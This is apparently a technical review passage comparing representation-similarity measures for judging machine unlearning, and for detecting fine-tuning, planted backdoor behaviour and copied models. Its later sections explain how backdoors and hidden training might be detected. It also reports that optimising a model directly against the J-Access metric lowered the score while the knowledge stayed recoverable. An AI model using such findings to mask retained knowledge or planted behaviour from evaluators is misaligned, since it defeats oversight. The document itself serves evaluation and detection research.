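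The gradient for a linear layer's weights is proportional to the input activation. If an input is active only on forgotten content, training on the retain set hardly changes its weights, so an update to those weights should survive. This argument is weaker when relearning includes forget-set data, because that data activates those inputs again.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested it under that condition, on 30 unlearned models from five methods. The rank correlation with the rise in reproduced text was -0.78 for FRAG and -0.36 for weight distance. A more negative value means a better predictor of resistance. Without the models from their own unlearning method, which follows the same principle, the values were -0.74 and -0.10. FRAG mainly separates methods that edit selected weights from those that change nearly all of them. Its scores are nearly identical within the second group, which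 includes gradient ascent and NPO. The study measures distances between weights rather than activations, so it weakens the general idea that a larger distance means more durable unlearning, but it does not directly test mean PCA distance.

Song and colleagues instead test whether forgotten knowledge is still close to the output. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten person without naming them. It takes activations from middle and late layers, estimates how the remaining layers would transform them, and uses the result to score every token in the vocabulary. If part of the person's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens but absent from the model's answer, the knowledge counts as accessible but unexpressed. A J-Access score of 0 matches a model trained only on the retain set, and a score of 1 matches the original model.

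Among 398 public models that had unlearned part of TOFU, the median score was 0.69. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover (rank correlation -0.70), but the score predicted how much they recovered less well (0.35). It could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, the version of the test that Song and colleagues had fixed in advance ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that unlearning disables a shared route to many facts, so the score reflects the state of that route rather than of each fact.

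J-Access agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), with a rank correlation of -0.72. Models with more accessible knowledge tended to show shallower deletion. Activation patching inserts one model's activations into another to test what the second model can recover from them. Some models combined deep deletion with little recovery. Gradient ascent paired with retain-set training had a depth score of 0.97 and a recovery rate of 2.5% under one set of training choices, but 0.34 and 80% under another. These results concern invented facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than knowledge from its main training.

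When Song and colleagues trained models to lower J-Access directly, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the recovery rate rose from 28% to 39%. The depth score hardly changed, so the training had lowered the J-Access score without removing the knowledge. Mean PCA distance would be even easier to manipulate, because a shift like change B can make it as large as a developer likes, and the next layer can cancel the shift. Xu and colleagues recommend using distance to tune the learning rate and number of requests, but anyone who does this needs a separate relearning test to check the result.

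## Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

For small models, mostly image classifiers, evaluators can also retrain a model and check whether unlearning moved the original towards the retrained one. This is a stricter test of unlearning than comparing the unlearned model only with the original.

### The three pairings

Three models give three pairs to compare, layer by layer and on the same inputs:

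- Original and retrained: how much leaving out the data changes the layer, which is the change that unlearning should imitate.
- Unlearned and original: how much unlearning changed the layer.
- Unlearned and retrained: how close unlearning came to its target.

Suppose that on the forget set the original and retrained models have a CKA of 0.6, and two retrained models with different seeds have 0.8, which is the realistic ceiling. The other two pairings could then give these results:

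| Unlearned–original | Unlearned–retrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | Unlearning left the layer as it was |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | The layer is as close to the retrained model as another retrained model would be |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The layer changed by about the right amount, but not towards the retrained model |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Unlearning destroyed most of the layer's structure |

Updating only the last layer leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so their result is always the one in the first row. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in many methods that can change the whole network. The hidden activations still separate the classes well, but the last layer's weights no longer fit them. They call this feature–classifier misalignment. To prevent it, they build the classifier from each class's average activations, so that the two stay aligned.

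### Matching outputs, different representations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs exactly without matching its representations. Their proof starts with a retrained model and adds the same nonzero vector z to its last hidden activations for every forget-set input. If the output weights W map z to zero (Wz = 0), every output stays the same although the forget-set activations have moved.

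The study's main measure would miss this difference because it computes CKA separately on the forget set and the retain set. Centring removes any vector added to the activations of every input in a set, so both scores would be 1. (The paper gives the formula without centring, but its lowest scores would be hard to explain if the code left it out.) Computing CKA on both sets together would detect the difference. In the four-input example, suppose inputs 3 and 4 are the forget set, and we add a third unit that outputs 5 for them, outputs 0 for the others and has no effect on the labels. CKA is then 1 on each set but 0.59 on all four inputs.

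Yong and colleagues used seven methods to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained ten reference models without that class, which took just under one GPU-hour in total. Comparing these models in pairs gave a reference interval for forget-set CKA of 0.777 to 0.836. Because ten is a small sample, they resampled the reference models 10,000 times and counted how often each unlearned model fell outside the interval. All seven unlearned models fell outside it in every resample, compared with 0.09% of resamples for another retrained model.

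The table covers the five methods that removed the class from the outputs and kept at least 96.9% accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB trains the model to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs elsewhere. SSD shrinks weights that Fisher information marks as important for the forget set, and Amnesiac trains on false labels. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces POUR-P, which removes the forgotten class's direction from the last hidden activations, and POUR-D, which trains the network to produce activations without that direction.

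| Model | CKA with retrained models, forget set | CKA with retrained models, retain set | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |

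On the forget set, only SSD and the two POUR methods produced models closer to the retrained models than the original was. POUR-D closed 23% of the gap between 0.580 and 0.800, and SSD closed 10%. SCRUB and Amnesiac produced models further from the retrained ones than the original was.

The retain-set column can show damage but little progress, because the original model already scores almost as high as another retrained model. The same is true of the three earlier layers in the study, where the original model has a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model.

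### The direction of the change

Yong and colleagues also measured the shift in average activation from the original model to the unlearned one, then computed the cosine between this shift and the shift from the original to a retrained model. The comparison only makes sense if the units correspond across networks, which they probably do here because the original and retrained networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.

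On the forget set, SCRUB scored 0.93 and SSD 0.88, compared with 0.96 for another retrained model. On the retain set, SCRUB scored -0.28 and SSD -0.34, compared with 0.54 for the retrained model. Yong and colleagues conclude that unlearning partly reproduces the effect of retraining when measured on the forget set, but fails to do so on the retain set.

The retain-set baseline is unfair to unlearned models. Suppose the averages differ only because of the random seed. The original model's average is m + a, and two retrained models' averages are m + b and m + c, where a, b and c are equally long and at right angles to each other. The shifts from the original are then b - a and c - a. Their cosine is 0.5 because both contain -a, so a retrained model's 0.54 is close to what the random seed alone would produce.

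An unlearned model starts at m + a, so a small, unrelated shift would have a cosine of about 0 with b - a. It would fall outside the paper's reference interval of 0.44 to 0.65 even if unlearning had done no harm. The negative scores suggest some movement away from the retrained models. The forget-set result is more convincing because 0.96 is far above 0.5, which means the retrained models must share a direction.

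Yong and colleagues also computed CKA on only the part of the activations that lies along the forget-set retraining shift. For a single direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' projections. For every method, similarity was lower along this direction than in the rest of the space. One direction may score low by chance, so they repeated the calculation with random directions and with the shifts between pairs of retrained models. The original model and both POUR models scored lower along the retraining shift than along either kind of control direction. SSD's score was near the middle of its scores for random directions. The claim that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the retraining direction therefore holds for some methods and is weak for others.

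### Linear probes as a check on erasure

The probe accuracies in the table come from a new last layer, trained on all ten classes with the rest of the network frozen. They are inconsistent with the CKA scores. SCRUB has about the same probe accuracy on the forgotten class as the retrained model, although its CKA is lower than the original model's. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA scores, but also the highest probe accuracy on the forgotten class of any unlearned model.

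Both results can be right because, with only one class in the forget set, CKA compares how the pictures within that class are arranged, while the probe tests whether the class can be separated from the other nine.

A class can stay readable after POUR-P appears to erase it completely. Le and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the activations of each class form a single point and the points are evenly spaced. Removing the forgotten class's direction moves its point to the origin, where the old classifier gives all the remaining classes the same score. Le and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but a probe can still recover the class because no other class shares its point. The probe gives the forgotten class a constant score, above the other classes' scores at the origin but below each retained class's score at its own point.

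The unlearned and retrained models have to be measured with the same probe. The retrained model scored 45% here but 77% in Gao and colleagues' study, and the choice of class, the pretraining or the training of the probe could explain the difference. Using the 77% baseline instead of the 45% one would make SSD's 70% look like complete erasure rather than a clear failure.

The probe also has to train on examples of the forgotten class. Dolgova and colleagues trained new last layers on the retain set alone, and every model then scored zero on the forgotten classes, even one that still recognised all the training pictures of those classes with its old last layer. Training on the retain set alone doesn't teach a last layer to predict the forgotten classes, so the zero scores give no information about the hidden activations.

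Dolgova and colleagues also cite *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a restoration-based analysis, among studies of whether class information that a model seems to have forgotten can still be recovered from its representations.

### Relearning from five pictures

To test whether the differences mattered in practice, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five pictures from the forget set. They counted how many epochs, or passes over the training pictures, it took for accuracy on unseen pictures of the forgotten class to reach 90%.

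| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D reached the threshold sooner than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. This suggests that they still held useful information about the forgotten class, although three runs per method is a small sample.

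SCRUB's apparent recovery is different, because training on the five pictures may only have taught the network to give every picture the forgotten label. Such a network would be 100% accurate on that class and 0% accurate on the rest.

CKA did not predict the speed of recovery. POUR-D was closer to the retrained models than SSD but recovered faster. Amnesiac was by far the furthest from them and never recovered, even though a probe could identify its forgotten class 75% of the time. A low CKA with the retrained model shows that unlearning failed to match that model's representations, but not that the forgotten class will be easy to relearn.

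### A composite score: the Representation Unlearning Score

Le and colleagues combine two CKA scores into the Representation Unlearning Score (RUS), the harmonic mean of a forgetting term F and a retention term R:

RUS = 2FR / (F + R).

R is the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the unlearned model and a reference model on the retain set. If the reference is a retrained model, F is the CKA between the same two models on the forget set. If only the original model is available, F is 1 minus the CKA between the unlearned model and the original on the forget set, so more change gives a higher score.

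For POUR-D on CIFAR-10, the CKA with the retrained model is 0.31 on the forget set and 0.94 on the retain set. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.31 × 0.94 / 1.25 = 0.47. With the original model as the reference, the CKA values are 0.23 and 0.95, so F is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 and RUS is 2 × 0.77 × 0.95 / 1.72 = 0.85. The choice of reference therefore determines whether the same model's score looks mediocre or excellent.

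| Model, CIFAR-10 | RUS with the retrained model as reference | RUS with the original as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.84 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| POUR-D | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Le and colleagues say that the two versions generally show a similar trend, but their results for gradient ascent differ. Gradient ascent scores close to the retrained model when the original is the reference, but when compared directly with the retrained model, it is further away than the untouched original is. With the original as the reference, any change on the forget set improves the score, even change beyond what retraining would cause. POUR-D even scores slightly above the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal.

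The problem is worse in their experiment on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images. They retrained only the last layer, so the retrained model has the same hidden activations as the original, and its RUS must be 0 when the original is the reference. POUR-D has the highest reported score, 0.63, so it is the furthest from this target.

A retrained model is a better reference, but scores against it need to be read alongside those of the untouched original and a separately retrained model. On CIFAR-100 the original scores 0.68, and no method in the comparison scores higher. POUR-D has the best result among methods that use only the forget set, at 0.65. Le and colleagues give the retrained model a perfect score because they compare it with itself. Applying the formula to Yong and colleagues' averages gives 0.86 for a separately retrained model, 0.71 for the original and 0.74 for POUR-D. A reader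 who sees only the 0.74 could easily take it for substantial progress, although it is just 0.03 above the original's score.

Reporting separate scores for the forget set and the retain set avoids much of this confusion. Anyone who needs a single score should also report the scores of the original model and a second retrained model.

### Do the representations have to match?

In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) made image transformers unlearn 3,000 individual pictures. They then compared the original, unlearned and retrained models in pairs, layer by layer, on CIFAR-100. Early layers stayed very similar in every pair, and later layers changed more. The unlearned models did not necessarily end up closer to the retrained model than the original was.

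These models still did well on the benchmark's two scores. One score uses the same formula as Kwon and colleagues' accuracy score, and the other replaces the forget-set accuracy in that formula with the result of a membership inference attack. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. It raised one transformer's accuracy-based score from 0.67 to 0.975 when applied in stages, starting with the least memorised pictures.

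Both scores depend only on the model's outputs, so the result agrees with Yong and colleagues' theorem. The two papers differ mainly on whether matching outputs should count as success. The CKA evidence is also limited, because Zhao and colleagues show it in heatmaps, without values in the text, and don't compare retrained models with each other. Their retrained models still classified about 70% of the removed CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, so removing scattered pictures probably changed the networks less than removing a whole class would. Much of the difference between the original and retrained models could come from the random seed, which would leave little for unlearning to reproduce.

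Dolgova and colleagues tested whether differences in features between unlearned and retrained models matter when the models are trained further. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small image transformer, froze the unlearned networks and trained new last layers on the retain set plus half of the forget set. Networks whose features differed more from the retrained models' then also differed more from them in accuracy on the forget set, except for the original network and one method that hardly changed it. The method that came closest to retraining on the usual accuracy tests had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set and one of the largest accuracy gaps after the new layers were trained. Matching a retrained model's outputs immediately after unlearning therefore doesn't ensure that the two will still match after further training.

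### Missing and leftover features

Dolgova and colleagues don't use CKA for this test because it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two models doesn't change its value. In the four-input example, CKA is 0.994 if the retrained model has both coordinates and the unlearned model has lost the second, which is damage. CKA is also 0.994 if the unlearned model has both coordinates and the retrained model has only the first, which is incomplete forgetting.

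Their alternative defines a feature as a pattern of responses across the inputs that recurs in the principal components of 20 models of the same kind. The missing share measures how much of the retrained models' features, weighted by strength, has no close match in the unlearned models. The leftover share is the same calculation with the roles reversed. For single models in the example, the two features have strengths 18 and 2. If the unlearned model lacks the second feature, the missing share is 2/√(18² + 2²) = 0.11 and the leftover share is 0. If the retrained model lacks it instead, the missing share is 0 and the leftover share is 0.11.

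Retraining without the forget set can add features as well as remove them. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset in which one signal predicts the label everywhere, while a second predicts it in the retain set and predicts the opposite in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, they make the second signal 99 times as strong there as in the retain set. The signal's contributions from the two sets then cancel, since 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99, and the original model never learns it. The retrained model sees only the retain set and comes to rely on the second signal almost entirely. An unlearning method that only suppresses existing features can't reproduce this change. Gradient ascent eventually can, but it may take almost as long as retraining.

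In the transformer experiment, retraining without the 20 classes also made features appear and disappear in similar amounts. The researchers then tested the frozen networks on Flowers-102, a flower-species recognition task. The retrained model scored 90.3%. A model unlearned with random labels had the largest share of missing features and scored 75.5%. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 89.7%, so this test measures damage to general features rather than whether erasure succeeded.

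Adding the missing features from a retrained network restored most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not. Dolgova and colleagues take this as evidence that the specific features matter, but each random feature was a weighted sum of activations the unlearned network already had, so it gave a linear classifier no new information. Features from another network could help just because they add information. Adding features from the original model, or from a network trained on other data, would be a fairer control.

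Retrained models can also be too different from each other to serve as a precise target. For the transformer, Dolgova and colleagues found that separately retrained models had a much higher CKA with the reference than any unlearned model. For ResNet-56, an image classifier trained from scratch, the retrained models were much less alike, and one unlearned model's CKA with the reference was about as high as another retrained model's, or slightly higher. The transformers started from the same pretrained weights, which probably kept them similar. Yong and colleagues' networks also started from pretrained weights, so their narrow reference interval may not apply to networks trained from scratch.

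The appropriate test depends on what access people have to the model. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough against attackers who see only the model's answers. If people can download the weights or train the model further, the hidden layers matter too. Several retrained models are then needed to establish how closely the unlearned model's hidden layers should match those of a retrained one.

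## Detecting fine-tuning, planted behaviour and copied models

Most of the comparisons so far start from a known change, usually unlearning. The same measures can also help show how someone fine-tuned a model, whether they trained in a hidden behaviour, or whether they built it from another developer's model. But ordinary differences in training data, probe text or model design can produce the same scores.

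### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserved a language model's earlier abilities better than SFT, even when both reached similar accuracy on a new task.

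Lower scores on old benchmarks could come from something superficial, such as a new answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the activations of each fine-tuned model with those of the original, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights, on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a local version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

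Their other experiments suggest that the source of the training answers explains much of this gap. The SFT answers came from other models, including DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, so SFT trained the model to produce unfamiliar text. Among four training methods tested on science questions, the two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not the model also learned from wrong answers. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL did. A low similarity score may therefore reflect unfamiliar training answers rather than SFT itself.

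Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how well different measures predict forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only on telling odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They then fitted a curve relating each measure to forgetting, using about 500 runs per training method, and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

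| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model's outputs, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted | 0.34 |

The same amount of activation change went with different amounts of forgetting in RL and SFT. This test used distances between activations, so it doesn't directly show how well CKA would predict forgetting. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

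The Fisher-weighted measure did much worse, which is surprising because Fisher information approximates the KL divergence for small changes. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

Counting unchanged weights is an unreliable way to recognise RL. Earlier work had reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this happened in their own runs because they used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many of RL's updates were too small to change the stored weight. When they trained in 32 bits, performance was the same but the weight changes were no longer sparse.

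### Clean and noisy training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on a deliberately corrupted copy of the same data. The researchers inserted wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical errors into 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. The experiments cover GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

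Wrong answers in the training data reduced performance and CKA the most. Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment was 58% after training with 40% wrong labels, compared with 94% after clean training. Typing and grammatical errors had little effect on accuracy and sometimes slightly improved it. CKA was generally high in the early layers and lower in the later ones, except for Qwen2 on translation.

The study includes a baseline that many others lack, the CKA between clean models trained with different random seeds. These scores were at least 0.890, while the scores under noise ranged from 0.11 to 0.42. Chance variation in training can't explain a difference this large.

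However, the effect of noise also depended on the seed. With 40% wrong labels, three Llama-2 runs on sentiment ended with accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, while the clean runs scored about 94%. A single run therefore isn't enough to link a score to an amount of bad data.

The researchers also separated test inputs whose predictions had changed from those whose predictions had stayed the same. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% wrong labels, the final layer's CKA was 0.260 for the changed group and 0.612 for the unchanged group. Since the second value is also below 1, the wrong labels seem to have altered the representations even where the prediction stayed the same.

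The gap between the groups is harder to interpret. If the noisy model had swapped positive and negative for every input in the first group, the main component would have reversed its sign. CKA doesn't depend on sign, so the score could have stayed near 1. The score could also fall because of which inputs are in the group. If most of the changed inputs were originally positive, for example, the contrast between positive and negative would no longer dominate the comparison. In Llama-2 on question answering, the changed inputs scored slightly higher than the unchanged ones.

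### How much a layer changes and how much it matters

CKA can show which layers changed most during fine-tuning, but the task may depend on different ones. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, examined both how much layers changed and how much the task depended on them. They used four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on six datasets for the same three kinds of task.

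To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge connects the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted version without the key information. For sentiment, for example, a mask replaces the words that express an opinion.
2. For each edge, record how much the corruption changes what the later component receives.
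3. Take the dot product of this change with the gradient of the task score, which here is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one.
4. Average over inputs, and rank the edges by the size of the result.

This is a linear estimate, so Li and colleagues checked it with interventions. They replaced the signals on the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted input, then did the same for 400 random edges. Across twelve combinations of model and task, replacing the top edges' signals cut performance by 79–86%, while replacing the random edges' signals cut it by 44–67%. Keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of the original performance. The ranking is informative, but the damage from replacing random edges' signals shows that many other edges matter too.

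The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, to between 0.7 and 0.9. By the earlier conversion, a CKA of 0.7 corresponds to a change perpendicular to the original Gram matrix and about 100% of its length, and a CKA of 0.9 to one about 48% of its length. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

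The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient for this claim. Its layer-by-layer plots compare importance with changes in attention (how much each token draws on earlier ones), not with CKA. The CKA curves support the conclusion only indirectly, and they have at least two other possible explanations.

Changes accumulate in the residual stream, so even if fine-tuning changed every layer's contribution by a similar amount, the stream could differ most near the final layers.

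Massive activations could also hide changes in the middle layers. Li and colleagues give each token its own row, so the extreme first-token values described earlier could keep CKA high in Llama-2-7B until those values disappear near the output, where the reported drop occurs. Recomputing the curves without the affected tokens would test this.

A layer's importance to a task is also different from the importance of its change. A layer may be essential both before and after fine-tuning even though its weights barely change. A more direct test of the change would restore the original weights of one layer at a time and measure how much of the new ability disappears. Usama and Chang's activation-replacement test, described earlier, comes closer to this.

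Li and colleagues tested whether changes to important components cause forgetting. They froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest on the first task and tested the model on the second. It performed between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not freeze an equal number of other components for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

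### Hidden training with a trusted earlier version

If an evaluator has a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected change, the first step is to compare the weights directly. If all the weights match and both copies run on the same software, the models are identical and no probe set is needed. If the weights differ, activations can help show what the difference does.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can reveal what the fine-tuning data was like. The researchers ran original and fine-tuned models on random text unrelated to the fine-tuning and took the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations while it was writing, the resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content.

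Minder and colleagues studied models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, some of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An AI agent with access to the activation differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than agents that could only question the model. They suspect that these traces of fine-tuning come from overfitting to narrow data. The absence of such traces is therefore weak evidence that no fine-tuning took place, especially if the training data may have been broad.

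CKA could miss this kind of trace, because centring removes any vector that fine-tuning adds to every text's activations at a given token position. The full distance between the two averages is a better measure, though the direction of the difference is more informative than its length.

A large change is not evidence of a planted behaviour. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered CKNNA to 0.56 in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, while a backdoor that affects few inputs might hardly lower it. If the developer has documented some legitimate fine-tuning, the evaluator can repeat it from the trusted copy and compare the result with the suspect model. Any difference will include chance variation between training runs, so the evaluator needs to repeat the fine-tuning several times.

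### Hidden training without an earlier version

Without an earlier version of the model, an evaluator has no "before" measurement. The evaluator can look for properties that distinguish altered models from unaltered ones, but needs examples of both to learn those properties.

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier can learn to recognise whether a language model has undergone unlearning from its output scores, or even from its text alone. Accuracy could exceed 90% on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, which helps an evaluator who doesn't know what the developer removed. Unlearning also left traces in the intermediate activations and was easier to detect in larger models.

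Such a classifier needs labelled examples from models with a known history. If the examples without unlearning include no ordinarily fine-tuned models, it might learn to recognise fine-tuning in general rather than unlearning. Its accuracy on a new kind of model or a new unlearning method needs separate testing.

The earlier evidence on backdoors and curvature is conflicting and relies on a clean model for comparison. The noise study has the same limitation, because its low CKA scores came from comparing each noisy model with a clean counterpart. An evaluator who has only the suspect model can't compute those scores.

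Many models are fine-tuned copies of public ones. If the evaluator can identify the public model that a suspect model came from, they may be able to use it in place of the missing version for a before-and-after comparison.

### Copied models

A company that suspects someone of copying its model can't always compare the weights directly, because the copy's units may be in a different order and long fine-tuning can change the weights substantially. Two methods therefore use CKA, which ignores the order of the units.

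REEF, a method from 2025, runs the same 200 questions through both models and compares their activations using CKA. In its usual setup, as described in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the activations come from the last token at layer 18. Under REEF, a score below 0.5 counts as a sign that the models are unrelated.

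Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, compare how the two models' attention responds to a small change in the text:

1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word but have conflicting meanings, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect.
2. For each attention head, subtract the attention table for the first prompt from the table for the second.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of the difference, which summarise its size and shape.
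4. Put the values from all heads into one row per prompt pair, and compute CKA between the two models' tables.

For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each row has 3,072 numbers. The rows can have different lengths in the two models, so the method still works after someone removes layers or heads.

Zhang and colleagues report similarity scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. Their method gave scores above 0.985 for all six models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, including one trained on another 700 billion tokens. Comparing the weights directly gave scores as low as 0.51 for the same six models.

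### False matches between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues tested whether high CKA is specific to copied models. They first reproduced the small-sample bias described earlier. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, two sets of unrelated random activations had a CKA of 0.976, and debiasing reduced it to 0.001.

After debiasing, seven independently trained language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and three Qwen models, still had similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80 with each other, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the models' weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. They conclude that training makes independent models more similar, probably because the models learn from similar data with similar objectives.

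The average of 0.46 also shows that some of the similarity doesn't come from training. Some of it may come from the last token. In any one model, even an untrained one, questions that end in the same token start with the same vector at that position. A few questions with a different ending could then dominate CKA. Averaging over tokens or using texts with varied endings would show how much this matters.

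In a reproduction of REEF with base and instruction-tuned versions of the seven models, debiasing lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646 and that of related pairs from 0.843 to 0.801. The two groups still overlapped, as the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version but 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues count the second pair as unrelated because neither model derives from the other, although the same developer trained both and may have reused some data.

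They then tested several methods on a larger collection of 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, which included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models.

| Method | What it compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs identified at a threshold of 0.5 | Unrelated pairs rejected at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations, with CKA | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
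| AttnDiff | Changes in attention, with CKA | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| PCS | Weights, directly | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| TrFP | Movement between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

PCS can't read one type of compressed model, so its results cover slightly fewer pairs. TrFP is the alternative that Tang and colleagues propose.

At a threshold of 0.5, REEF would have classified every unrelated model as a copy. That threshold may understate AttnDiff's accuracy, because its two averages are far apart and a higher threshold might separate copies from unrelated models well. The paper gives no results for other thresholds. To set a fair threshold, an evaluator should compare the suspect with many models known to be independent and check whether it is clearly more similar to its supposed source than to them.

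AttnDiff's average of 0.751 for unrelated pairs is much higher than the 0.22 that Zhang and colleagues report as an upper limit. Both tests used 60 prompt pairs, so small samples alone don't explain the difference, but the choice of prompts and models may. Longer prompts, or a change earlier in the prompt, could affect the attention differences similarly across many models, which would raise the CKA scores between them.

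The disagreement matters for borderline cases such as FuseLLM, which combines several models through their output distributions rather than their weights. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8 between FuseLLM and two of its sources, OpenLLaMA and MPT, and they present this as substantial. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the average unrelated pair scored almost as high.

### Comparing movement between layers

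TrFP measures how the activations for an input move from layer to layer. It records three numbers at each layer:

- the length of the layer's change to the activation vector, divided by the vector's length before the change;
- how much this ratio differs from the previous layer's;
- the distance between the current vector and the one that entered the first layer.

Suppose an activation vector starts at (3,0), moves to (3,4) in the first layer and to (0,4) in the second. The first layer changes the vector by a length of 4, and the second by a length of 3. Dividing each change by the vector's length before it gives ratios of 4/3, or 1.33, and 3/5, or 0.6. The second ratio minus the first is -0.73, and the vector ends at a distance of 5 from its start. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these numbers.

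Tang and colleagues subtract each layer's average over the inputs and rescale the three kinds of number so that none dominates. They then compute the cosine between the two models' triplets for each input and layer, and average these cosines to get the final score. They match layers by relative position if the models have different depths.

TrFP was close to 1 for the six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and about 0.81 between a merged model and its three sources. Its perfect result in the table is promising, but the test models came from the same seven families in which Tang and colleagues first observed the pattern. An independent test would need new families, especially unrelated models that share a design and much of their training data.

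One result also needs checking. A smaller model, made by pruning Llama-2-7B and training it further, had a similarity to the original of 0.67 on REEF and 0.91 on TrFP. After fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, these scores rose to 0.9992 and 0.9996, although the direct comparison of weights stayed at 0.03. Such fine-tuning should not make a pruned model almost identical to its ancestor. A few dominant inputs could explain the jump in REEF's CKA score, but probably not the one in TrFP, so the comparison may contain a mistake.

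Even a reliable match shows only that two models are related, not which came first or whether both derive from a third model that anyone may use. Release dates, licences and checkpoints saved during training are better evidence on those questions.

### When nobody knows which inputs are affected

A planted behaviour may affect only a few inputs, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which. Suppose a layer varies equally in all directions, the probe set is large, and an update replaces the activations for a share f of the inputs with unrelated ones of the same size. If the other inputs stay the same, then

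CKA ≈ (1 − f)².

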